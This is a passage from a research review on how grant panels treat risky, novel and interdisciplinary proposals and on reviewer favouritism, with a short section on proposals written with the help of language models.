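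They also could not see which grant holders had applied for renewal. A grant may have ended because its renewal application failed or because its holder did not apply. They argue that most holders do apply, because 35.9% of the grants in their 2015 sample were renewed, which is close to the success rate for applications. This evidence is only suggestive, because a researcher who fails can apply again, so the success rate per researcher may be higher than the rate per application.

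The study's risk scores come from the papers of the grant cycle that had just ended, not from the renewal proposal, so they apply to the renewal only if a risky project stays risky. The study also leaves out grants that produced no papers, which probably include some of the worst failures. And a panel that turns down a renewal after disappointing results is penalizing failure, which may be reasonable even for a funder that wants to support risky work.

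Azoulay and Greenblatt regard their estimates as a lower bound, because the riskiest proposals may never have won a first grant. This is plausible if their adjustments account adequately for quality. If risky grants were also weaker in ways the data do not capture, the true penalty could be smaller than estimated. Using a standard test, they calculated that unmeasured factors would have to matter at least as much as the measured ones to fully explain the gaps. They still describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

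### The patent test

If panels hold risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants that win renewal should turn out better than the safe ones. The economist Gary Becker proposed a similar way to detect discrimination. Azoulay and Greenblatt applied the idea to grants by counting how often patents cited papers from renewed grants.

The most disruptive grants received about 115% more patent citations than those in the middle. Grants with the most extreme outcomes received 46% more, and those that pivoted most received 36% more. Grants that stood out most received 16% more, which is indistinguishable from zero. After the researchers adjusted for each grant's papers, the results for disruption and pivoting remained, but the result for extreme outcomes reversed, with grants that had the narrowest range of outcomes receiving the most patent citations.

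This evidence for a higher standard is weaker than it looks, because the test compares averages. Suppose the values of safe projects are spread evenly between 4 and 6 points and those of risky projects between 0 and 10, and a panel funds everything above 5. The funded safe projects will average 5.5 and the funded risky ones 7.5, even though both faced the same standard. A better test would compare the projects that barely won renewal. The patent counts also appear to cover the same papers that supplied the risk scores, so a grant with one famous paper will tend to score high on extreme outcomes and attract patents, whatever the panel thought of it.

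### Past novelty at the European Research Council

The European Research Council (ERC) decides on both first and later awards, and its records include rejected applicants. The European Union set up the ERC in 2007 to fund "high-risk/high-gain" research in all fields. In the first stage, a panel reads a short proposal and the applicant's CV, and advances slightly more than a fifth of applicants to the second stage. Outside experts then review the full proposals, and the panel funds about half.

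Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, examined applications from 2007 to 2013. Their main analysis covers about 8,700 applications from people who had published in the previous five years. They did not have the proposals, so they measured the novelty of the applicants' earlier papers.

Veugelers and her coauthors searched each paper's reference list for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. A new pair counted for more if other papers seldom cited the two journals alongside the same other journals. They then identified the most novel 1% of papers in each field and year. They considered an applicant's record highly novel if it included at least one of these papers, and 14% of applicants had such a record.

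The raw success rates of these applicants were close to the average. A penalty appeared once the researchers adjusted for number of publications, country, panel, year, gender and career stage. They estimated it at −0.19, with a standard error of 0.05, in a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes. A penalty of this size would lower an applicant's chance of success from 10% to about 7%. Having a paper among the most cited 1% in its field would raise a 10% chance to about 20%.

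Veugelers and colleagues stress adjusting for such highly cited papers, but doing so only moved the estimate from −0.194 to −0.190, so other adjustments must explain the difference from the raw figures. Adjusting for the number of publications is a likely explanation, because people who publish a lot have more chances to write one very unusual paper and also do better in the first stage.

The penalty appeared at both stages. It would lower a 20% chance of passing the first stage to about 16%, and a 50% chance at the second to about 45%. Who lost out depended on citations:

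- Applicants with both highly cited and highly novel papers did worse than other highly cited applicants in the first stage, but not detectably worse in the second.
- Applicants with highly novel papers but no highly cited ones did worse in the second stage, with no clear penalty in the first.

Veugelers and colleagues also report a larger penalty for early-career applicants (−0.21, standard error 0.06) than for established ones (−0.17, standard error 0.07), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), adds that the penalty fell especially on applicants without a top host institution. Its title and abstract describe the measure as novelty, whereas the earlier version used it as a proxy for risk.

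The penalty also depended on the threshold for novelty. When the researchers counted applicants with a paper in the most novel 5%, the penalty was somewhat smaller and disappeared in the second stage. In the medical-school experiment, the most novel proposals received the lowest scores.

None of this shows that ERC panels disliked novel *proposals*, because an applicant with an unusual past paper may have proposed something conventional. Panels may still give a lot of weight to an applicant's record. Research on Research Institute's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) describes an experiment at the Dutch Research Council, in a competition for early-career awards of €800,000. Half the panellists saw a CV and a full proposal, and half saw a CV and a one-paragraph summary. The two groups' rankings did not detectably differ. If ERC panels work similarly, an applicant's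 record could affect the decision more than the new idea does.

Rejection may also discourage applicants from doing novel work later. Among early-career applicants who reached the second stage, those who were rejected became less likely to publish highly novel papers over the next five years, while those who won funding became slightly more likely to. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the rejected applicants had learned that novelty is not rewarded. If applicants hold back their unusual ideas, later funding records will understate any penalty for novelty, because the proposals most likely to be penalized will not have been submitted.

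### Swiss grants and the age of ideas at NIH

Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021) reached a similar conclusion with the same measure of novelty. They studied Sinergia, a Swiss National Science Foundation scheme for groundbreaking collaborative projects, with an average grant of 1.6 million francs. They report in Research Professional News that the foundation funded 114 of the 255 applications they analysed, which 775 researchers submitted between 2008 and 2012. Researchers with a record of novel work were more likely than others to apply, but they received lower ratings on average and were less likely to win funding. The sample is small, so this study is weaker evidence than the ERC one.

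In a French study that Veugelers and colleagues summarise, Carayol and Lanoë (2018) found that researchers with a record of novel work applied more often to programmes for new research areas but were not more likely to win. The programmes may have attracted their intended applicants without favouring them in selection.

Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) studied NIH funding using published papers rather than grant applications. They dated each biomedical paper by the year its newest idea first appeared in the literature, then calculated the share of papers in each age group that had NIH support. *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) reports that, among papers from 2010 to 2014, this share was highest for ideas of middling age and lower for both the newest and the oldest. Papers from the 1990s did not show this pattern.

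Stephan and Franzoni consider the change consistent with growing caution at NIH, but other explanations are possible. Research on an idea that first appeared in 2012 could hardly have been proposed, funded and completed in time for a paper in 2013. Such delays also existed in the 1990s, so they explain the change only if they have grown longer. New ideas may also have come more often from companies or from countries where NIH funds little research. The study compares published papers, so it cannot show whether anyone applied to NIH and was rejected.

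### Proposals written with AI

In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, Qian, Wen and colleagues asked whether proposals written with the help of language models resemble work that agencies already fund, and whether they do better. They obtained about 4,100 confidential proposals to NIH and 1,600 to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), including unsuccessful ones, from two large universities. They also collected about 131,000 public award abstracts from 2021 to 2025.

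To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common. They recorded how often each word appeared in the original sentences and in the rewritten ones. They then treated the sentences of a later abstract as a mixture,

(1 − *α*) × human wording + *α* × model wording,

and estimated *α*, the share of sentences that a model had modified. From 2023, the abstracts formed two groups. One showed almost no AI use, and the other clustered around 10% to 15%. The method cannot detect researchers who used a model to find an idea and then wrote the abstract themselves.

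The researchers also measured how far each abstract's text was, on average, from everything the same agency had funded the year before. At both agencies, abstracts with more AI use were closer to that recent work. Awards at the 75th percentile of AI use were less distinctive than those at the 25th, by about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH. The pattern held when the researchers compared only abstracts by the same investigator.

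Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) attributes lower originality to the models. But researchers may also rely on them more when writing routine proposals, and a model could make an abstract's wording more typical without changing the idea.

At NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a four-percentage-point higher chance of funding. NIH projects with more AI use in their abstracts also produced about 5% more papers, but there was no detectable increase in highly cited ones. At NSF, Qian and colleagues found no significant association with funding or publications. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian suggests that reviewers may favour incremental projects that are easy to carry out, and that AI helps applicants fit this template, but he calls this speculation.

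The NIH funding result is uncertain because it is significant only when the researchers compare proposals from the same investigator. The simpler comparisons gave estimates of 0.04 and 0.06, each with a standard error of 0.06. The number of observations also rises from 1,783 to 5,632 as the models add fields and investigators, apparently because a proposal with several investigators is then counted several times. The standard errors account for repeated observations of an investigator but not of a proposal, so they are probably too small.

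The evidence for a difference between the agencies is weaker still. The NSF estimate is 0.02, but its 95% confidence interval (−0.16 to 0.21) includes the NIH estimate of 0.19. The study has too few NSF proposals to establish whether the two agencies differ.

### Why the directions differ

| Study | Funder | Measure | Stage | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and Greenblatt | NIH | Risk, from the grant's papers | Renewal | Lower by 4.0 to 11.1 points, highest tenth against lowest |
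| Azoulay and Greenblatt | NIH | Novelty, from the grant's papers | Renewal | Higher, by about as much as risk lowers it |
| Veugelers and colleagues | ERC | Any highly novel paper in the past five years | Both stages of application | Lower, for example 7% instead of 10% |
| Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin | Swiss National Science Foundation | Novelty of applicants' past papers | Application | Lower ratings and chance of funding |
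| Packalen and Bhattacharya | NIH | Age of the newest idea in a paper | Published work | Lower share for the newest ideas in 2010–2014, but not in the 1990s |
| Qian and colleagues | NIH | AI use, which went with less distinctive abstracts | Application | Funding higher by 4 points with more AI use |
| Qian and colleagues | NSF | The same | Application | No detectable difference in funding |

The sharpest conflict is between the ERC, where novelty was associated with less funding, and NIH renewals, where it was associated with more. This may partly be because the two studies measured different kinds of novelty. The NIH study gave a grant a high novelty score if many of its keyword pairs were recent, so a topic that hundreds of laboratories had just taken up could score high. The ERC study counted applicants as novel if they had at least one paper with an extremely unusual set of references.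 Reviewers could easily like recent topics while distrusting unusual combinations.

The applicants also differed in whether they had results to show. Someone renewing a grant on a new topic has already published papers from the grant, so the panel can see that the idea produced results. An ERC panel usually has to decide before the proposed work has produced any. If reviewers dislike uncertainty more than novelty, new ideas should do better once there are results to show. Both studies fit this explanation, but neither tested it.

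The two NIH findings about new ideas can also both be true. NIH could award few grants on new topics but readily renew the ones it does award. Azoulay and Greenblatt would see only the awarded grants, while Packalen and Bhattacharya's figures would reflect how few there were.

A direct test would measure the novelty of the proposals themselves, including the rejected ones. The study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation did this and found no significant association between novelty and funding. Qian and colleagues also had the data for such a test, the distinctiveness and outcome of thousands of confidential proposals. They related both distinctiveness and outcome to AI use but did not report whether more distinctive proposals were less likely to be funded.

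## Do committees favour work close to their own?

At the medical school, reviewers were harsh on proposals close to their own work. This contrasts with Travis and Collins's 1991 argument that reviewers favour scientists who share their views on disputed questions. They based it on observing grant committees of the UK's Science and Engineering Research Council.

Later studies have found that reviewers tend to be harsher on topics they know well and kinder to people they have worked with or whose research they use.

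### Favouring a school, a friend or an institution

Some committee members Travis and Collins observed thought they needed to know which camp a referee belonged to in order to interpret the referee's report. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) repeats two of their examples from physics. One member complained that the referees were "a club" that failed to move with the times. Another asked for extra reports on a proposal because its referees all "belonged to a mutual admiration society".

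Travis and Collins called this cognitive particularism and thought it mattered more than ordinary cronyism. A reviewer who helps friends or colleagues may send money to the wrong people, but those people probably hold a variety of scientific views, so the direction of research changes little. But if reviewers help only those who agree with them, a whole line of research can lose its funding. Akerlof and Michaillat reach a similar conclusion in *Beetles, Biased Promotions, and Persistence of False Belief*, using a theoretical model of academic promotion in which a false theory can survive indefinitely if tenured scientists favour candidates who share their beliefs.

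These observations show that committee members thought in terms of camps, but not how often a camp decided the outcome. The member who asked for more reports was even trying to correct the problem.

Researchers have measured cronyism more often. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, Wennerås and Wold (1997) found that applicants from a reviewer's own institution received an extra 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in a Swedish competition for medical fellowships. But colleagues may also share scientific views, so such a bonus could reflect friendship or agreement.

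### Closeness and expertise at NIH

Reviewers may also favour someone's work simply because it is good. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) tried to separate favouritism from merit using 93,558 applications for R01 grants between 1992 and 2005. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the five years before the meeting. NIH's conflict-of-interest rules already bar co-authors, advisers and colleagues from taking part, so the measure mainly captures intellectual ties.

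Reviewers, like everyone else, cite good scientists more, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. Li got around this by using the difference between "permanent" and temporary members of study sections. An average meeting had 17 permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and 13 temporary ones. Permanent members have more influence because they attend every discussion and usually assess eight to ten applications each, while temporary members assess one or two. The two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times.

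Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of reviewers had cited. Suppose the only reviewer who has cited Anna is a permanent member, and the only one who has cited Ben is a temporary member. If Anna has a better chance of funding, the likely reason is that the permanent member has more influence.

Before any adjustment, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant was associated with a 3.3-percentage-point higher chance of funding. Adjusting for the applicant's record reduced this to 1.5 points, and holding the total number of close reviewers constant reduced it to 0.7. The average chance was 21.4%, so 0.7 points is a relative increase of about 3.1%. The estimate in the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), is 2.2%, according to Teplitskiy and colleagues.

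To test whether close reviewers were also better judges, Li needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications. R01 applicants have to present so many preliminary results that they often publish the work even if they don't win the grant. Li searched for papers by each applicant that matched the proposal's title and appeared no later than a year after the meeting, which is too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She counted their citations up to 2008. Funded and unfunded applications with the same score had similar citation counts, which suggests that winning the grant did not inflate the measure.

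In simplified form, her draft estimates the chance of funding, in percentage points, as

0.49*P* + 0.67*Q* + 0.42*CQ* + other factors,

where *P* is the number of permanent members who had cited the applicant, *Q* is the later citations in hundreds, and *C* is 1 if at least one permanent member had cited the applicant and 0 otherwise. The first term is favouritism, because it raises the applicant's chance whatever the quality of the work. The term with *CQ* is expertise, because it makes the decision depend more on quality. An increase in quality of one standard deviation (302 citations) raised the chance of funding by 2.0 points for applicants whom no permanent member had cited, and by 3.3 points for the others.

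Close reviewers were both more favourable and better informed, but the evidence for expertise may be stronger than the evidence for favouritism. In one version of the published analysis, Li split the applications into quarters by quality, measured from papers published in the year before the meeting. An extra permanent close reviewer raised the chance of funding by 1.9 percentage points for applications in the best quarter and had no detectable effect in the other three. Pure favouritism should have helped weak applications too, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an increase of half a percentage point for them.

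### Would excluding close reviewers help?

Li simulated what would have happened if committees had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else, which removed both the favouritism and the extra knowledge. The funding decision changed for about 2,500 applications, and the funded group produced 2% to 3% fewer papers and citations. On this measure, excluding close reviewers would do slightly more harm than good. Li describes the margin cautiously in the published abstract, writing that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

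The calculation uses citations to measure the value of research, which is a problem if schools of thought exist. Members of a large school can cite one another, so a committee that favours the school will appear to have chosen well. The committee would also appear to lose little by overlooking very novel work, because such work tends to gain citations late.

Bias may also do harm outside the simulation. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that researchers who expect a committee to be biased against their field may put less effort into their work and applications. She also said in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that a field that looks "clubby" may put off students from outside it.

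Li's main comparison also leaves out applicants whom no reviewer had cited, since they had no close reviewers whose influence could vary. Her published figures imply that they were about 40% of the sample. A separate analysis, which followed the same applicants across different meetings, includes them. In that analysis, an additional close reviewer raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points regardless of quality. When an applicant had no close reviewer, the quality of the application barely predicted whether it was funded. This is worrying for unconventional research, because committees seem to have had trouble recognising good proposals when nobody present used the applicant's work.

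### Co-authors and their co-authors at PLOS ONE

Reviewers should have less room for preference when judging whether a finished paper is sound than when predicting whether a project will succeed. *PLOS ONE*, a large scientific journal, asks reviewers to judge only whether a paper is scientifically valid and to ignore its importance and novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues obtained the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience papers submitted there in 2011 and 2012. They coded each recommendation from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept) and measured how far apart the reviewer and the nearest author were in a network of co-authors. A past co-author is one step away, a co-author's co-author is two, and everyone else is three or more. Reviewers could see the authors' names.

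The researchers compared first-round reviews of the same paper, so the paper's quality cannot explain the differences. Scores fell by 0.11 points with each step of distance (standard error 0.03). Compared with past co-authors, reviewers two steps away gave scores 0.14 points lower, and those further away gave scores 0.23 points lower. In a related model, the predicted chance of recommending rejection was 7.1% for past co-authors and 20.4% for the most distant group.

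Teplitskiy and colleagues attribute this mainly to schools of thought. Differences in taste should matter little when reviewers judge only validity. Nepotism should also have little effect, because the journal accepts about 70% of submissions and authors don't compete for a fixed number of places. Reviewers two steps away have little to gain from helping an author, yet they gave higher scores than more distant reviewers. Neuroscientists have disputes that could divide them into such schools, for example over whether to study single neurons or whole networks, and how far results from mice apply to humans.

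The argument is plausible but indirect, because the researchers did not measure what anyone believed. The comparison that best distinguishes schools of thought from nepotism is between reviewers two steps away and those further off, and that gap is only 0.09 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation. People two steps apart may still know each other well. Authors could also suggest reviewers at the time. They had suggested more than half of the past co-authors who reviewed their papers, and presumably chose people they expected to be friendly. The regressions do not adjust for this, so some of the apparent effect of closeness may come from the authors' choice of reviewer.

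### Proposals and teams that cross fields

A proposal that combines several fields may have reviewers whose own work is close to one part of it and far from the rest. In a 2016 study in *Nature*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua analysed all 18,476 applications to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. They scored each one by how evenly it was spread across fields and how different those fields were. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to win funding, even after they adjusted for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

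This is a large study of real proposals, including rejected ones, but it has no independent measure of quality. Combining fields is hard, and that may have made some of the proposals weaker. The study also cannot show whether the reviewers were distant from the work or knew one part well and disliked how the applicants had handled it.

Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2019) studied teams applying to the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Teams whose members differed more in skills, education or scientific ability were generally less likely to win grants, but those that did win tended to be more successful afterwards. This could mean the council held diverse teams to a higher standard, although averages are weak evidence of that, as with the patents from risky NIH grants.

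Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest, as one possible cause, that journal editors struggle to find suitable reviewers for work that crosses boundaries, and so send it to people who are a poor fit and possibly harsher. In their data, the effect of distance was nearly twice as large when they compared different papers (0.20 points per step) as when they compared reviews of the same paper. Distant reviewers must therefore have received papers that other reviewers also scored lower. Those papers may have been harder to match with reviewers, or they may have been worse.

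### Why close reviewers are harsh in some studies and kind in others

| Study | What made a reviewer close | Names visible? | Scores given after discussion? | Close reviewers were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Shared keywords | No | No | Harsher |
| Gallo and colleagues | Self-rated expertise in the subject | Yes | No | Harsher |
| Li | Had cited the applicant | Yes | Yes | Kinder |
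| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Had written papers with an author, or with an author's co-author | Yes | No | Kinder |

The experts in the study by Gallo and colleagues were harsher even though they could see who had applied, so hiding applicants' names cannot be the whole explanation.

Favouritism can also occur without committee discussion, since reviewers at *PLOS ONE* scored papers alone in the first round and favoured authors close to them. But discussion may strengthen it. NIH committees use preliminary scores to drop the weakest third to half of applications before the meeting. In Li's draft, an extra permanent close reviewer raised an application's chance of surviving this stage by just over 0.5%, and its chance of being funded by 3.1%. Close reviewers may have had most of their influence by speaking up for an applicant at the meeting. Li suggests they may also have made more effort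 when an application was near the funding line.

*Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues) found a similar pattern in elections to China's national academies of science and engineering. Candidates from the same hometown as a committee member were 39% more likely to be elected, and the whole advantage came from the stage with an in-person meeting. Winners with hometown ties were half as likely as other winners to have a high-impact publication, so the committees were probably not using inside knowledge to find better scientists. These were elections to an honour, though, and grant committees may behave differently.

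Differences in how the studies measured closeness seem to explain their results best. Both studies that measured knowledge of the topic found harsher reviews, while the studies that found kinder ones measured a link to the person or their work. Li's measure falls between these, because a reviewer can cite a stranger. But citing someone usually means finding their research useful, whereas two people can share every keyword and still think each other's work is poor. This explanation is reasonable but untested, as there are only four studies and they also differ in many other ways.

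Shared methods may matter as well. A reviewer who studies memory by recording from single neurons might welcome another recording study of memory but object to a computer model of it because she doubts that such models explain anything. Topic keywords would count her as close to both. Health Research Alliance's *Types of Bias* (2024), a training handout for grant reviewers, defines "expertise bias" as experts being harsher than non-experts and preferring approaches like their own. Both can be true if reviewers are strict about their topic but make an exception for work that uses their own methods. Co-authors often share methods, which would help to explain the kindness at *PLOS ONE*. None of the four studies measured topic and method separately, so this remains a guess.

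In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviewed 52 experiments on peer review and concluded that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. He argues that experts with different training notice different features of the same work, especially when it is very new, so their disagreements can be systematic.

### A proposal with no close reviewer

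Suppose a biologist asks a neuroscience panel to fund a study of electrical signals in fungi. None of the ten members works on fungi or has cited her. A competing proposal concerns signals in mouse neurons, which two members study. On a scale from 1 to 10, both proposals deserve an 8 and the average proposal deserves a 6. The panel funds every proposal with a mean score of at least 6.9.

Reviewers who don't know a subject well will find it hard to tell an excellent proposal from an average one, so their scores will stay close to the average. Let each reviewer's score be

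6 + *s*(*q* − 6) + *b*,

where *q* is the score the proposal deserves, *s* is the share of its difference from the average that the reviewer can detect, and *b* is any bonus or deduction for closeness. Say that *s* is 0.4 for distant reviewers and 1 for close ones. A distant reviewer then gives either proposal 6 + 0.4 × 2, or 6.8. All ten members are distant from the fungal study, so its mean is 6.8 and the panel rejects it.

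If close reviewers are kind and add half a point, the two mouse specialists each give the mouse study 8.5. Its mean is (2 × 8.5 + 8 × 6.8) / 10, or 7.14, and the panel funds it. If close reviewers are harsh and deduct half a point, the specialists each give it 7.5. The mean is then 6.94, and the panel still funds it. Even harsh specialists help an excellent proposal in this example, because they recognise its quality and the other members do not.

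The result changes if both proposals are only average. With harsh specialists, the mouse study gets 5.9 and the fungal study 6.0, so having no close reviewer helps slightly. But this doesn't affect funding here, because both proposals fall well below the funding line.

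## Why would reviewers and panels mark novelty down?

A novel proposal may do badly because nobody on the panel knows enough to see how good it is. But panels might also mark down novel work they understand well. Reviewers may notice what could go wrong more than what could go right, and hearing from colleagues may make them more critical. Averaging scores can hide strong support from a few reviewers. Applicants who expect this may propose something safer.

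Researchers have tested these explanations mostly on work that was risky or that divided reviewers, which is not always the same as novel work.

### Visible risks and vague benefits

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, ran an experiment on how reviewers weigh a project's risks against its strengths. They recruited 605 experienced reviewers, about 95% of whom had recently served on NIH panels. Each imagined hearing a colleague summarise an R01 application, then scored it without seeing the application.

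Everyone scored two written summaries of 300 to 400 words. One was a control that described a project with no weaknesses. The other contained one of three problems, which the researchers assigned at random to about 200 people each. They list the problems in a conference abstract, *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers’ Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*:

- The investigator had little experience of leading independent research.
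- The approach lacked pilot studies.
- The project had both problems.

All the summaries presented the hypotheses as quite novel, so the experiment tests for a penalty on risk, not on novelty.

Most participants gave the risky project a worse overall score than the control. The share was 65% when the risk was an inexperienced investigator, 79% when it was the approach and 88% when it was both. This is hardly surprising, since the control had no such problem. It is harder to establish whether reviewers gave the problem too much weight.

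The best evidence comes from the separate ratings that participants gave for innovation, approach and other criteria. For the control, rating innovation one point worse multiplied the odds of a worse overall score by 2.2, and rating the approach one point worse multiplied them by 3.3. When the approach was risky, the published coefficients imply multipliers of about 0.9 for innovation and 4.3 for approach, so reviewers' opinion of the idea's originality no longer predicted their overall score. But everyone had read the same description of the idea, so the innovation ratings differed because some reviewers were more impressed by it than others, not because some proposals were more innovative.

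Gallo and Schmaling estimate that the odds of a worse overall score were 15 times as high for the inexperienced investigator as for the control, 22 times as high for the risky approach and 36 times as high for both (confidence interval 8.5 to 154). The actual penalty is probably smaller than these ratios, because they seem to apply to a proposal rated 0 on every criterion, which is impossible on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). For the risky approach, the coefficients imply a ratio of about 11 for a proposal rated 1 on every criterion and about 6 for one rated 2 on every criterion.

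The wording of the summaries may explain some of the result. They mentioned "high potential for translational impact" without describing the impact, but included a specific warning that if the first stage of the risky approach revealed toxicity, the rest of the project could not go ahead. Gallo and Schmaling suggest that reviewers gave more weight to the risk because they had more information about it. Real proposals often have the same imbalance, because they describe the methods in detail while the benefits may be years away. An experiment that described the benefits as concretely as the risks would show how much of the reviewers' caution comes from this imbalance.

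Cautious personalities don't seem to be the cause. The researchers used a questionnaire on openness to experience as a stand-in for tolerance of risk, and participants' answers did not predict the overall scores they gave. Openness may be a poor stand-in, though, and fewer than 8% of the people invited took part.

In *Risk evaluation in peer review of grant applications*, a survey by Gallo, Thompson and colleagues (2018), 58% of reviewers said that the risks of innovative research had affected their scores. Only 27% of applicants recalled any comment about risk in their latest feedback, while 53% recalled comments on methods. Reviewers may be deducting points for risk without telling applicants. But the 58% and 27% figures aren't directly comparable, because reviewers were describing their general habits and applicants were describing one set of comments.

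Some reviewers do forgive weaknesses. In *Peer reviewers’ dilemmas*, an interview study about grants in the medical humanities and social sciences, one reviewer overlooked a poorly specified governance plan, partly because they knew the applicant. Another was harsher on a "terrifically exciting project" because they pictured the researcher "swamped with data". If familiarity with an applicant makes reviewers more tolerant, newcomers with risky ideas will be at a disadvantage. This would fit the NIH renewals, where most penalties for risk were larger for researchers new to R01 funding.

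### Seeing other reviewers' scores

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded*, tested what happens when reviewers learn their colleagues' opinions, using two real competitions at a US medical school. The 2017 competition received 47 short ideas for using computation to solve health problems and offered prizes of up to $1,000. The 2018 competition received 50 proposals for research on the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body, and offered grants of up to $50,000. Across both, 369 reviewers completed 761 reviews. Applicants and reviewers did not know one another's names.

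Each reviewer first scored a proposal alone, on a scale where higher was better. Almost all of them then saw a range of scores, such as 1–3, which the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers, and could change their own. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Lane and colleagues call this stronger response to lower scores a negativity bias.

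This comparison has a weakness, because reviewers who gave a very high score could not be shown higher ones. Only those who gave a middling score could be shown either higher or lower scores. In this group of 430 reviews, reviewers cut their scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, a difference smaller than its margin of error. The gap widens to 0.16 points after adjusting for the original score, and to 0.40 when comparing reviews by the same person. By a rough calculation, neither gap is two standard errors from zero. Reviewers clearly moved towards their supposed colleagues' scores, but the evidence that they moved further down than up is only suggestive.

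The reviewers' comments suggest a possible reason for such an asymmetry. In the second competition, the researchers asked reviewers to explain why they had or hadn't changed their scores, and coded 286 of the replies. Among reviewers who had seen lower scores, 85% of comments discussed the proposal itself, such as its impact, design or feasibility, compared with 74% among those who had seen higher scores and 62% among those who had seen similar ones. The remaining comments were mostly about the reviewer's own confidence or agreement with others. Comments about the proposal averaged 32 words, and the others averaged 13.

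For example, one reviewer who had given a 5 saw scores of 1–3, cut the score to 3, and wrote that the applicants had not explained how they would handle a confounding factor. Another, who had given a 2, saw scores of 4–6 and kept the 2, writing, "My score is not influenced by other reviewers' evaluation."

Lane and colleagues conclude that reviewers who see low scores from others look again for flaws they missed, while those who see high scores do not search as hard for strengths. This is plausible, but the reviewers explained themselves on the same page where they revised their scores, so some may have decided to follow the others and then looked for a reason. The experiment also leaves out the social pressure of real meetings, where a reviewer may not want to look lenient in front of colleagues.

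To estimate the effect on funding, the researchers picked out 160 reviews in which the invented range happened to contain the real average of the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers lowered their scores in 40 of these, raised them in 14 and left the rest unchanged, though this balance also depends on how many reviewers saw lower scores and how many saw higher ones. Ranking the proposals by the revised scores would have replaced four of the ten winners in the first competition and two of the five in the second.

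Lane and colleagues did not measure how novel or risky the proposals were. If the asymmetry is real, discussion would hurt novel work only if that work has more visible flaws than familiar work or gets more mixed scores. The effect may also be small in ordinary panels. In the Marie Curie Actions, the scores raters agreed on in meetings were very close to the average of their individual scores.

### What averaging leaves out

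Suppose five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 10, where 10 is best, and the funding line is 7.0.

| Proposal | Scores | Panel mean | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 7, 7, 7, 8, 7 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Novel | 10, 10, 5, 4, 5 | 6.8 | No |

The novel proposal loses because its mean is lower, even though two reviewers gave it a 10. Averaging does not deduct anything for disagreement, so if two of the novel proposal's lower scores had been a point higher, its mean would also be 7.2 and the funder would treat the two proposals alike. The objection to averaging is that strong support from a few experts may be a sign of value that the mean does not capture.

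Many scientists seem to agree with this objection. In *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants to rank projects for funding, four at a time. Each project had a real title and abstract, along with 30 invented reviewer scores and their mean and standard deviation. The study assigned the scores at random, so differences between the projects could not explain the preferences it found.

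Participants cared most about a project's mean score. Raising it by one standard deviation increased the project's chance of selection by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. They also liked disagreement among the scores, which the researchers measured by the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Raising the variance by one standard deviation increased a project's chance by 1.8 percentage points. The preference for disagreement was stronger among participants whose own research was closer to the project.

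Carson and colleagues report that participants would accept a mean score 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more unit of variance. In the example above, the variance is about 7.0 for the novel proposal and 0.2 for the familiar one. Adding 0.1 points per unit of variance gives the novel proposal 7.5 and the familiar one 7.2, which reverses their order. The 0.1 matches the ratio of two coefficients measured in standard deviations, so the rate in points may differ, but the novel proposal would score higher at any rate above about 0.06.

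When Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to reviewers' scores from this and earlier studies, about 5% of funding decisions changed on average. With the preferences of the participants closest to each topic, the figure was 10%. The choices involved no real money, so participants may have been bolder than they would be with a budget to defend. Only about 9% of the scientists contacted took part.

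The participants also gave good and bad reviews about equal weight. Replacing a middling score with the worst possible one reduced a project's chance of being chosen by nearly as much as replacing it with the best possible one increased it. This contrasts with the main result of Lane and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Carson's participants compared other people's scores and had no score of their own to revise. In actual funding decisions, a single bad review can greatly reduce a proposal's chance of funding. Carson and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jerrim and de Vries in which one negative review lowered it from around 55% to around 25%. Some foundations respond with golden tickets, which let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest.

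### Does novelty divide reviewers?

Averaging can work against novelty in this way only if novel proposals get more divided scores than familiar ones. Carson and colleagues assume this, but their experiment cannot test it because they assigned the scores at random.

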